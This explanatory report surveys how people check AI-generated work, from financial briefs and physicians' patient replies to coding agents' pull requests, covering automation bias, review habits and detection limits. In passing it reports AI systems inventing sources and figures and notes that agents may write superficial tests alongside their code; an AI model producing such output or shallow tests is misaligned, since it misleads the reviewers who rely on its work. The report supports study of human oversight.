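# Verifying AI output at work: review practices, error detection and the limits of metrics

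## What does checking AI output involve?

Checking AI output means deciding whether something an AI system produced is good enough to use. The output may be a legal memo, a program, a table of figures or a summary of a patient's notes. AI systems draft such work in minutes, but whoever publishes, files or ships it is still responsible for its mistakes. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes that her fellow engineer David Woods described as early as 1985 how machines take over much of the work and, in practice, many of the decisions, while a person remains responsible. Feigh uses "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people then spend checking whether the output is accurate and appropriate.

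### The three-company brief

One small office task involves most of the difficulties of checking AI output. An analyst asks an AI system for a one-page brief on three companies. For each company, the brief should give revenue (the money from sales), net income (the profit left after all costs, interest and tax) and operating margin (the profit from running the business, before interest and tax, as a share of revenue). The figures come from the quarterly reports that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. The finished brief has nine figures and a few sentences about what they mean.

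*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, describes two imaginary analysts who use AI to draft a brief of this kind, which takes ninety minutes by hand. The first analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst saves far more time, but the client receives a brief with two wrong figures and has no particular reason to doubt them.

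Those two figures are defects. A defect is anything in a piece of work that its owner would send back if they noticed it, which is roughly how Lijo uses the word. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, from the American body that certifies software testers, defines a defect as a flaw that can cause a component or system to fail at its required function. A later wording, on the testing company imbus's site, covers any work product that falls short of its requirements or specifications. The international quality standard ISO 9000, as quoted in the EU railway agency's glossary, ties the word to the intended or specified use. Few office briefs come with a written specification, so the owner's judgment is the more practical test, although it means that what counts as a defect depends partly on who is judging. Revenue rounded to the nearest hundred million might be acceptable on a slide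 but not in a loan application.

An escaped defect is one that passes every check and reaches the person who uses the work. Software testers also use the term for a defect that gets past one level of testing, even if a later level catches it. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) give the public example of the consulting firm Deloitte Australia, which formally apologised after its A$440,000 report for the federal government was found to contain several AI-generated errors.

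The first analyst carried out an editorial review, in which a person reads one piece of work, corrects it and decides whether it may go out. A formal evaluation is a repeatable test of a system on a fixed set of tasks, scored by stated rules. For example, someone might have the AI system write two hundred briefs with known answers and count the wrong figures. The count estimates how the system performs on briefs of that kind, but it does not show whether the analyst's own brief contains errors. An audit is an independent check of finished work, usually on a random sample, to learn how often defects remain. In Lijo's version, the auditor starts only after the worker has handed over the brief, and does not know whether the worker had help from AI.

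### Which defects a reader can see

A reviewer can find some defects by reading the output carefully, but has to check it against a filing or the client's original request to find others.

| Defect | How it might look in the brief | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure from the wrong period | Six months' revenue under the heading "quarter" | The filing; reading helps only if the figure clashes with another on the page |
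| Invented source | A footnote to an investor presentation that does not exist | An attempt to open the source |
| Correct figure, wrong conclusion | "Company B has the best margin", above a table in which Company C's is higher | Reading, if the conclusion rests on figures in the brief; otherwise the filing |
| Omission | No mention that half of one company's net income came from selling a building | The filing, plus a sense of what the client needs; a blank cell shows at once |
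| Sound answer to the wrong question | Correct annual figures for a client who wanted the latest quarter | The client's request |

The table lists only some of the ways numbers can be wrong. When Lijo turned the brief into an experiment, the planted errors included year-to-date totals, another company's figure, transposed digits and margins calculated from the wrong numerator. Arithmetic exposes a few of these. Suppose a company has revenue of $500 million, operating income of $60 million and net income of $45 million. Its operating margin is 60 divided by 500, or 12%. If the AI system divided net income instead, the brief will show 9%, and a reader with a calculator may notice that 9% is the net income on the same page divided by the revenue. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models verify financial statements, includes errors that arithmetic can expose, in which a stated change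 from one year to the next doesn't equal the difference between the two years' values. But if all of a company's figures come from the March quarter instead of the June quarter, every ratio will still match the figures. The blog post *Automation and Validation* (2025) describes consistency checks like these as necessary but not sufficient.

Expertise helps reviewers find more errors by reading. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) sorts fifteen common errors in financial documents by what it takes to detect them. Anyone can spot a redundant statement, but recognizing a misused term or an incorrect legal reference requires knowledge of finance, and noticing a contradiction between two clauses requires following the whole document. However, an accountant who reads only the brief is no better than anyone else at spotting a plausible number taken from the wrong column.

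Invented material can also appear outside footnotes. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions on company filings, lists four such problems as separate errors: made-up numbers, comparisons between companies without sufficient evidence, trends the filings don't support, and conclusions that go further than the facts. A claim that Company B's margin "continues to improve" would be an unsupported trend if the AI system had looked at only one quarter, and a reader would need the earlier filings to check it.

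Omissions and misread questions are harder still to catch, because every statement on the page may be true. A Microsoft (2026) developer blog uses the term "the miss" for output that is incomplete but contains nothing technically wrong. *FinSAgent* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions from company filings, reports that misread questions made up as much as 31% of the baseline systems' errors. The study's own system, which takes account of what the filings contain before it splits up a question, cut that share to 15% on one set of questions and 6% on another. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often an answer was wrong.

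### Where work can be checked

Software teams have the most formal chain of checks. A programmer proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", colleagues review it, automatic tests run, someone approves it, and the change goes into production, where real users depend on it. A brief can go through similar checks before the client opens it, which is the equivalent of going into production.

The person who wrote the prompt knows best what was asked. They know, for example, that the client wanted figures for the latest quarter, and they can ask the AI system where each figure came from. But they have also just watched a complete draft appear in seconds, and people who work with usually reliable machines tend to accept a suggestion and overlook the evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias.

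A second reader who has not seen the brief before is more likely to notice a sentence that does not follow. The other errors this reader can find depend on which documents come with the brief. The reader needs the filings to catch the wrong-period revenue and the client's request to catch the misread question.

An automatic test checks only what its rules state. *Stop asking large language models to verify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists questions that ordinary software can settle without judgment: whether a reference's identifier leads anywhere, whether a quoted passage appears in the cited document, and whether a publication date falls within a given period. For the brief, such a test could confirm that each footnote links to a real filing. It would not show that the filing supports the sentence unless someone had also written a rule for that.

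Code that runs can still give badly wrong results. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked an OpenAI coding model, since replaced by newer ones, twenty times for a script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets where they knew the true effects. Three scripts failed to run, which any automatic test would have caught. The other seventeen ran, but five of them produced extreme errors, and in two of those the typical error exceeded 100 billion standard deviations. The causes were conceptual, such as weighting the sample incorrectly. A test that checked only whether the code ran would have passed all five.

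A manager who signs off sees the brief late and often briefly, but knows the client and the stakes, and can ask whether anyone opened the filings. Signing off adds little unless the manager asks. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, argue that a nominal human in the loop is not enough. They warn that when expert reviewers resign, the junior colleagues who replace them may trust AI-generated content more and sign it off rapidly. This is a warning, not a measured finding, but it is easy to see how an error could get through. The analyst trusts the draft, the second reader assumes that the analyst compared the numbers, the automatic test confirms that the links work, and the manager sees two names on the page. The March revenue figure then goes to the client after four checks without anyone having looked at a filing.

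An audit comes too late for that client, except as a correction. But the auditor has the filings open and no deadline to meet, and the audit also shows how well the earlier checks work. ASTQB's glossary defines a measure of this called the defect detection percentage, which is the number of defects found in a check divided by that number plus all the defects found later. If the second reader found eight defects in a month's briefs and an audit of the same briefs found two more, the reader's score is 80%. If nobody checked the briefs again, the same reader would score 100%. Even the audited score may be too high, since auditors miss defects too.

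### Why polish no longer shows care

Readers could once use the quality of the writing to decide how closely to check a document. Someone who rushed the figures in a brief had often rushed the wording too, so typos and clumsy sentences were a warning. In *Ignore the Writing*, a proposal for changing peer review, Kostakos (2026) describes how scientific reviewers similarly took clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. This did little harm when writing well took effort, but AI can now produce competent prose on demand, regardless of the quality of the underlying work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes one result as "polished mediocrity", a hastily conceived study with thin results but clean figures and properly formatted references.

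In code, too, consistent names, neat layout and a comment above each function were once a sign that the programmer had thought about the next person to read it. AI systems produce all of these by default, even when the code contains a conceptual mistake.

*LLM verification* (2025) presents a simple model of the problem. A reader cannot observe a book's quality directly, but better books tend to have better covers, so the overall impression is a good guide. Once every book can have a good cover, the impression is less informative, and the reader gives more weight to other signals, such as the author's reputation. If AI made it easy to observe quality directly, reputation would matter less. In an office, the first case means that a manager starts to judge the brief by who sent it. An analyst's reputation is some help, but it does not show whether they opened the filings for this brief.

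Some experimental evidence suggests that readers have not become wary of fluent text. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), people who saw no signals about sources gave fluent false text an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a gap that chance could easily produce. This null result gives no sign that fluent wording made readers more cautious, though it does not prove that they cannot tell true text from false. People working outside their own field are probably most at risk. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* (2026) that readers with no standard of their own rely on fluency and structure instead, and that some errors give no reason to look again.

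### Checking a draft and writing one

Checking can be much quicker than writing. Lijo's careful analyst checks the brief in well under half the time it takes to write by hand. But checking and writing are different tasks, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. The writer opens each filing, sees the three-month and six-month columns side by side and picks one, while the checker receives only the number. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read, so the checker probably also knows the material less well.

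A checker has no obvious point at which to stop, whereas writers generally know when they have finished. As Feigh points out, the checker cannot tell in advance whether the draft contains a mistake, let alone what kind or in which line. Correcting a mistake also creates more to check. A new revenue figure, for example, changes the operating margin and perhaps the sentence that compares it with the other two companies. When the checker finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the draft is clean or the check was too shallow.

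Lijo's experiment suggests how many errors a shallow check can miss. An AI system reviewed drafts and could look up a fixed number of lines in the companies' statements. Each defective draft contained one wrong figure, planted on purpose. With one lookup the reviewer corrected 32% of the errors, with three 48%, and with nine, enough to cover every line, all of them. With no lookups it corrected none, but a correction counted only if it gave the true value, which a reviewer could hardly supply without the statements. People might do better or worse than this one model. Checking was also easier in this experiment because every defect was a wrong figure, so nine lookups were enough to find them all. No set number of lookups would be enough to find omissions, or to identify the other questions that the client might have meant.

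## How do people check AI output at work today?

Most people who use AI say they check its output at least sometimes, but far fewer describe comparing it with anything else. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked 1,503 US adults an open question about whether, why and how they check AI results (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or not at all. Only 13% said "always". Another 28% just answered yes, which could mean anything from glancing at the draft to comparing it fully with the sources.

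### What people say they do

The survey represents the US public, not the workforce, and fewer than half of the respondents used AI for work tasks, but several gave work as their reason for checking. Some said they were responsible for the results or feared looking stupid in front of colleagues, and one did "not want to send something wrong out to a client". Another worked for a company that requires staff to check every response. Those who didn't check said they trusted the tool, used it for nothing important, or wanted to save time, and one called checking "an extra step".

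The most common method was to compare the answer with another source, which 25% of the 890 mentioned. They typically used a search engine or opened the links the AI system supplied, and a few asked an expert or a second AI tool. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who rely on this habit skip the check when the errors are hard to spot. Revenue from the wrong quarter, for example, would not look suspicious.

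In the summer of 2025, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked researchers who write code, most of them at US universities, to describe one recent task for which they had used AI and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable (*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 2026). The team collected 527 accounts and could classify 506. Many accounts mentioned more than one method.

| How the researcher checked the AI system's code | Share of 506 accounts |
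|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the data it produced | 22.5% |
| Read it | 19.4% |
| Looked at the resulting chart | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field, or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI system to explain it | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |
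| Did the calculation by hand | 1.2% |
| Compared it with a second AI system's answer | 0.4% |

Code that runs can still give wrong answers, as in Perrett and colleagues' experiment, so running it is a sensible start but not always enough. How much this matters depends on the task. Of the 88 researchers who had asked for help with a bug, 31 only ran the code, which is reasonable if the aim was to make an error message go away. Of the 59 who used AI for mathematical or scientific computing, only 7 did no more than run the code. Others compared the output with textbook examples, published results or an earlier version of the program. One researcher, who was preparing data, made two small files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on those first.

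The figures for tests and colleagues may be too low. O'Brien and colleagues counted a method only if the account mentioned it explicitly, and in the same sample 29% said they regularly use unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts of a program) and 34% said they regularly use code review. Some people may have tested the AI system's code but not mentioned it. Still, they were asked how they had decided that the output was acceptable, and nearly all their answers mentioned neither a test nor a second person.

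The researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. Those who used several methods, or stricter ones, were not measurably more confident. Confidence in the evaluation tended to rise with confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match) and with confidence in doing the task without AI (0.30). So if a manager asks an analyst "are you sure you checked this?", the answer may reflect the analyst's opinion of the tool more than the quality of the check. Years of programming experience made no clear difference to the methods researchers used, but those with less than about four years' experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while more experienced ones tended to trust themselves more.

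The confidence questions came from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025), an earlier survey in which 319 office and professional workers gave 936 examples of how they used AI. Those with more confidence in the AI system reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically. Because the same people rated their confidence and reported their effort, the survey can't show that trusting AI made them think less critically. People may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

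### Skipped checks and workslop

Workers seem less careful in surveys that ask about skipped checks. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% is consistent with the 75% in the US survey who check at least sometimes, because someone who checks most drafts but not all belongs in both groups.

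"Workslop" is unchecked AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so someone else has to interpret, correct or redo it. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University popularised the term in a September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article. In their survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and recipients estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with.

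The two-hour figure is hard to interpret. Respondents estimated it from memory, and an irritating memo probably seems to have taken longer than it did. They also decided for themselves what counted as workslop, often by guessing whether AI was involved. Colleagues sent each other bad memos before AI, so respondents would have spent some of that time dealing with poor work anyway. A better estimate would compare records of the time people spent on corrections before and after their colleagues started using AI.

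Reports of checking are also weak evidence, because people know they are supposed to check, particularly where their employer requires it, and so have a motive to say that they do. They may also honestly remember a quick read as a check. None of these surveys compared the answers with what respondents had done or counted the errors they had missed.

Who ran and funded the surveys also matters a little, because a company has reasons to prefer some questions to others, and the wording of the question seems to make a large difference here. Kelley and two co-authors work at Google, which sells AI systems, and the other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute. Most of Lee's co-authors worked at Microsoft, which also sells AI systems. The consulting firm KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped to fund the 47-country survey, and BetterUp sells coaching to the employers whose staff complain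 of workslop. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty work at two universities and a US national laboratory. There is no sign that any sponsor distorted the results.

### What software records show

Programmers leave better evidence of how they check AI output, because many of them work on GitHub, a site where anyone can see a public project's code and the discussion of each proposed change. AI systems called coding agents can now write a change and submit it themselves as a pull request. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the program. GitHub records who commented on, approved and merged the change, and when.

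Pull request records suggest that many AI-written code changes get little visible human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Other AI systems often wrote the entire review when there was one. People took part in the recorded review of only 15.9% of the pull requests.

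Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 AI-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests from the same set of projects. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Much of the low rate of human review for AI-written code may therefore come from the kind of project that uses coding agents, since some projects review very little of anything. The records also don't show silent reviews, so a maintainer who reads every line and merges the change without comment looks the same as one who never opened it.

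The comments in those reviews did differ. Duma and colleagues sorted human comments into instructions to an AI agent (such as "fix this test"), messages to other automatic tools, and everything else. Instructions to agents made up 25.9% of the human comments on AI-written pull requests, but only 1.6% of those on human-written ones. The "everything else" group, which contains the comments that evaluate the code, made up 65.5% on AI-written pull requests and 93.6% on human-written ones. Even 65.5% overstates the amount of evaluation, because the group also includes "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). The researchers tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but could not do so consistently. An instruction to fix something can also follow a careful reading, so the number of comments is weak evidence of how closely anyone looked.

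### Why the studies disagree

Other studies of the same question report quite different numbers, partly because they count different things. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 364 AI-written pull requests that maintainers had merged. Of these, 79.1% had no visible exchange of feedback and revision and no edits by a reviewer. They may still have been reviewed, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no reason to ask for a revision. The share with visible human involvement was 29 of 49 for GitHub's Copilot but 1 of 167 for OpenAI's Codex, so the overall percentage depends heavily on which agents are in the sample.

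Findings also depend on when the data were collected. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed projects over time and looked only at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written ones had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. Maintainers seem to have been willing to merge agents' work unchecked at first, but later treated it much like anyone else's. Studies that rely on data from the first half of 2025 would miss this change.

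It is also hard to decide who counts as an independent reviewer. A programmer who tells an agent to write a change, reads the result and merges it could be seen as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author approving their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of AI-written pull requests were examined only by the person who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no reviewer besides their author. AI-written changes get more independent review than human ones if the person who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't. Given the risk of automation bias, an analyst who checks their own AI-written brief seems closer to an author approving their own work.

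Comparisons of merge rates can also reverse when they are made within projects rather than across them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests that agents had written without disclosure and 78.9% of those by people, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. But within the same project, maintainers were 4.0 points less likely to merge the undisclosed AI-written changes. This can happen when agents do more of their work in projects that accept nearly everything, because a comparison across all projects then mostly reflects where the agents work.

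Whether a change is accepted may also depend on who has permission to merge it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make programs faster, compares AI-written and human-written pull requests in five projects, where almost all the AI-written ones came from the agent Devin. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the AI-written changes and 95% of the human-written ones. Maintainers merged 41% of the AI-written changes and 80% of the human-written ones, a gap that lack of attention doesn't explain. One reason is that other people approved the agents' work less often, 35% of the time against 53%. The other reason, which is unrelated to code quality, is that human authors often merged their own changes without anyone's approval, which Devin could seldom do. Approved changes were merged about 95% of the time, whether a person or an agent had written them.

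Agarwal and colleagues found that maintainers merged AI-written changes several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less, even after accounting for the number of lines changed. This could equally mean that the review was careless, that the tasks were simple, or that the programmer had read the code before the agent opened the pull request.

Lighter review does not necessarily let more errors through. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged AI-written pull requests with as many human-written ones from popular Python projects. The AI-written changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. However, maintainers had chosen to merge these changes, which were often for repetitive and well-defined tasks,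 so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if agents took on harder work with the same amount of review.

### Whether reviewers become more lenient

One respondent to the US survey said they used to check AI results but had grown more trusting with time. Reviewers on GitHub seem to change in a similar way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Both figures are low because many reviews only add a comment and leave the decision open. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in their first reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

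Reviewers on the same projects did not become more lenient towards human work. In January they approved it more often than AI work, but by June they approved AI work more often. Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, though. The companies behind the agents released improvements during those months, so more approvals and fewer complaints might have been the right response to better work.

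The findings of a second paper are a little less worrying. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the wording of 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers. The comments did not become vaguer or more repetitive, as they might have if the reviewers had begun to review without much thought. They stayed roughly the same length, and they mentioned particular pieces of code and asked for changes about as often as before. Reviewers seem to have said less in total but to have been just as specific when they did comment.

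Agarwal and colleagues found that more and more AI-written changes get a human review, and they describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. The two findings may be compatible. Yu and colleagues measured what happens during human reviews, and their data end in July 2025, about when the share of unreviewed merges peaked in the other study. More changes can get a review while each reviewer becomes easier to satisfy. A company that records only whether a review took place wouldn't detect that change in reviewers, even as it saw more changes being reviewed.

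### What reviewers say about AI-written code

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written code less, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving it. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would typically block an AI-written pull request until someone resolved the issue, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

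Reviewers also want different evidence for AI-written code. For human-written code, the most common answer was that tests cover the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written code, it was that the reviewer can reason through all the critical cases (55.2%), and only 23.8% chose tests. Some explained that an agent may write superficial tests along with the code, so the tests need checking too. Others missed having an author to ask. A colleague can usually explain why they made a choice, while the person who prompted the agent may not know.

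Rahman and colleagues also asked respondents to rank eight review activities by how much time they take. Running the code rose more than any other activity, from seventh place for human-written changes to fifth for AI-written ones. Reading the description to understand the change's purpose dropped from first to fourth. Thinking through the difficult logic took the most time for AI-written code, followed by checking the tests and looking at the surrounding code. The ranking suggests that reviewers of AI-written code rely less on the pull request's description and more on what they can test. In an office, that would mean spending less time on the covering note and more on the filings. The ranking doesn't show the order in which reviewers do these activities or whether they spend more time overall.

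These are also self-reports, with the same weaknesses as the surveys of office workers, and people who answer a long questionnaire about code review are probably more conscientious than average. The records support them in part. In the five projects with Devin's pull requests, other people approved AI-written changes less often than human-written ones. But in the larger group that Yu and colleagues followed, reviewers had become more willing to approve AI work than human work by the middle of 2025. Reviewers who say they are cautious may be describing what they intend to do when they have the time.

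### What checking costs

Lack of time is the obvious reason for skipping a check, but nobody seems to have measured well how long people spend checking. Records show how long a pull request was open, which is a poor guide to how long anyone spent reading it. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, but they wrote fewer comments in the later ones, so most of the extra time was probably spent waiting in a queue. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, notes that programmers may open a pull request before they have finished the work, so the time until the first approval can include some of the writing.

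The number of review rounds is a slightly better indicator of reviewers' effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. This suggests somewhat more work per change, but a round may take anywhere from a few minutes to several hours.

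O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which programmers using an early version of GitHub Copilot also spent a substantial share of their time verifying its suggestions. They cite one experiment in which programmers finished a set task much faster with AI, and another in which experienced programmers working on their own projects were slower with it. Checking may account for some of the difference, since people who know a project well have more to check a suggestion against, but neither result separates out the time spent checking. The tools have also improved a great deal since these studies.

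Checking also takes mental energy, the other part of Feigh's verification burden, and programmers often complain about this. In the blog posts and Reddit discussions that Agarwal and colleagues collected, one programmer writes that a few hours of reading AI-generated code is more draining than spending twice as long writing code. Others describe skimming when the queue gets too long. These people felt strongly enough to post, and some of the blogs belong to companies that sell review tools. But a researcher in the survey of scientific programmers described something similar. As a job became longer and more complicated, this person read less of the code and more often just ran it to see what happened. So checks may be thinnest on long and complicated jobs, where errors are hardest to spot.

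The extra work also tends to fall on someone other than the person who saved the time. Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer has to take on when AI-written code arrives without a clear reason for the change, evidence that it works, or a person who will answer for it. Workslop creates the same kind of work in offices. An analyst who sends the three-company brief unchecked saves time, but a manager who doesn't trust it must open the filings and compare all nine figures. If the analyst had noted the filing and column each figure came from, the manager could check the brief much faster. A time sheet that covers only the analyst would include the time saved but not the manager's work.

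## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers miss many errors even when they have the training to judge the draft. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI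 system's performance.

The experiment had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many of the misses were due to the AI drafts. A tired physician might overlook a blood clot even without an AI draft. But lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain all the misses, since primary-care physicians learn to recognise ketoacidosis in medical school. Several causes probably worked together, and other experiments separate them better.

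### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes, both with AI and with older automated systems. People act on a wrong suggestion, as when an analyst accepts a 9% operating margin although the filing implies 12%. They also overlook problems that the machine did not flag, as when an analyst never learns that a company sold a building because the draft does not mention it. According to the report, people make these mistakes because they like mental shortcuts and often assume that the machine's judgment is better than their own.

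*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes perhaps the clearest experiment in detail. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written its suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
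|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions, because the comparison is with mammograms that carried a correct suggestion, not with unaided work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. In that study, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to well below the unaided level. Following the advice may therefore be sensible overall if the AI system is usually right, even though it makes people worse at the cases where the system is wrong.

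People who like AI may be more likely to miss its errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which people classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. Among participants who thought the guidance came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. Attitudes made no such difference when participants thought the guidance came from humans.

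Reviewers can still miss errors after some training in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. About 30% of the physicians never consulted the AI system, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect. The trial had no untrained group, however, so the course may still have helped.

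GPT-4o's age matters less here than it would in a test of the model itself, because the researchers wrote the errors. A physician who believes a wrong suggestion would probably believe it whichever model's name was on it. Newer models mainly change how often errors occur and how hard they are to spot.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though also weaker. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, only some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The researchers could tell the two groups' clinical notes apart little better than chance, and they took this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have concluded anyway. Finding out whether doctors reject wrong assessments would require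 examining those assessments separately.

### Fading attention and rare errors

Attention fades when people watch for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948 by asking people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A reviewer with thirty similar briefs to approve has a somewhat comparable job. Reading a brief is more varied than watching a dial, but nearly every brief is fine and nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to react.

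Rare errors are also harder to catch, and tiredness has little to do with it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the "low-prevalence effect". Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage, and varied how often a tool was present. The last two columns below apply their miss rates to 1,000 images.

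| Images with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools in 1,000 images | Tools missed in 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

The searchers seem to have adjusted how long they looked to how often they found a tool. Someone who finds a tool in every second image has good reason to keep looking, but tends to give up sooner after ninety images without one. When tools were rarest, people typically stopped looking in less time than it took, on average, to find one. Stopping early was nearly always right because so few images contained a tool.

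Finding a wrong revenue figure is a different task from spotting a hammer in a suitcase, so these percentages do not carry over to office work. The mechanism probably does, because an office reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers detect errors. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study and 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Reviewers might catch a smaller share in an office where one brief in fifty is wrong. However, they may be more careful at work, where a client can complain, than in a simulation, where they know that nobody will come to harm.

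### How better AI can weaken checking

The same mechanisms explain how a more reliable AI system can make people worse at catching the remaining errors. When errors are rarer, reviewers stop looking sooner, have more reason to trust the system, and see less value in each check. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people operate a flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. People noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference appeared when they also had other tasks to do by hand, as most office reviewers do.

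A more recent experiment confirms that people rely more on AI they have seen succeed, but the effect was modest. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it drew a new diagram correctly. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the failure rate had stayed the same, a try would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, not counting the effort of writing the prompt. Bids therefore fell as failures increased, but by less than the tool's record justified.

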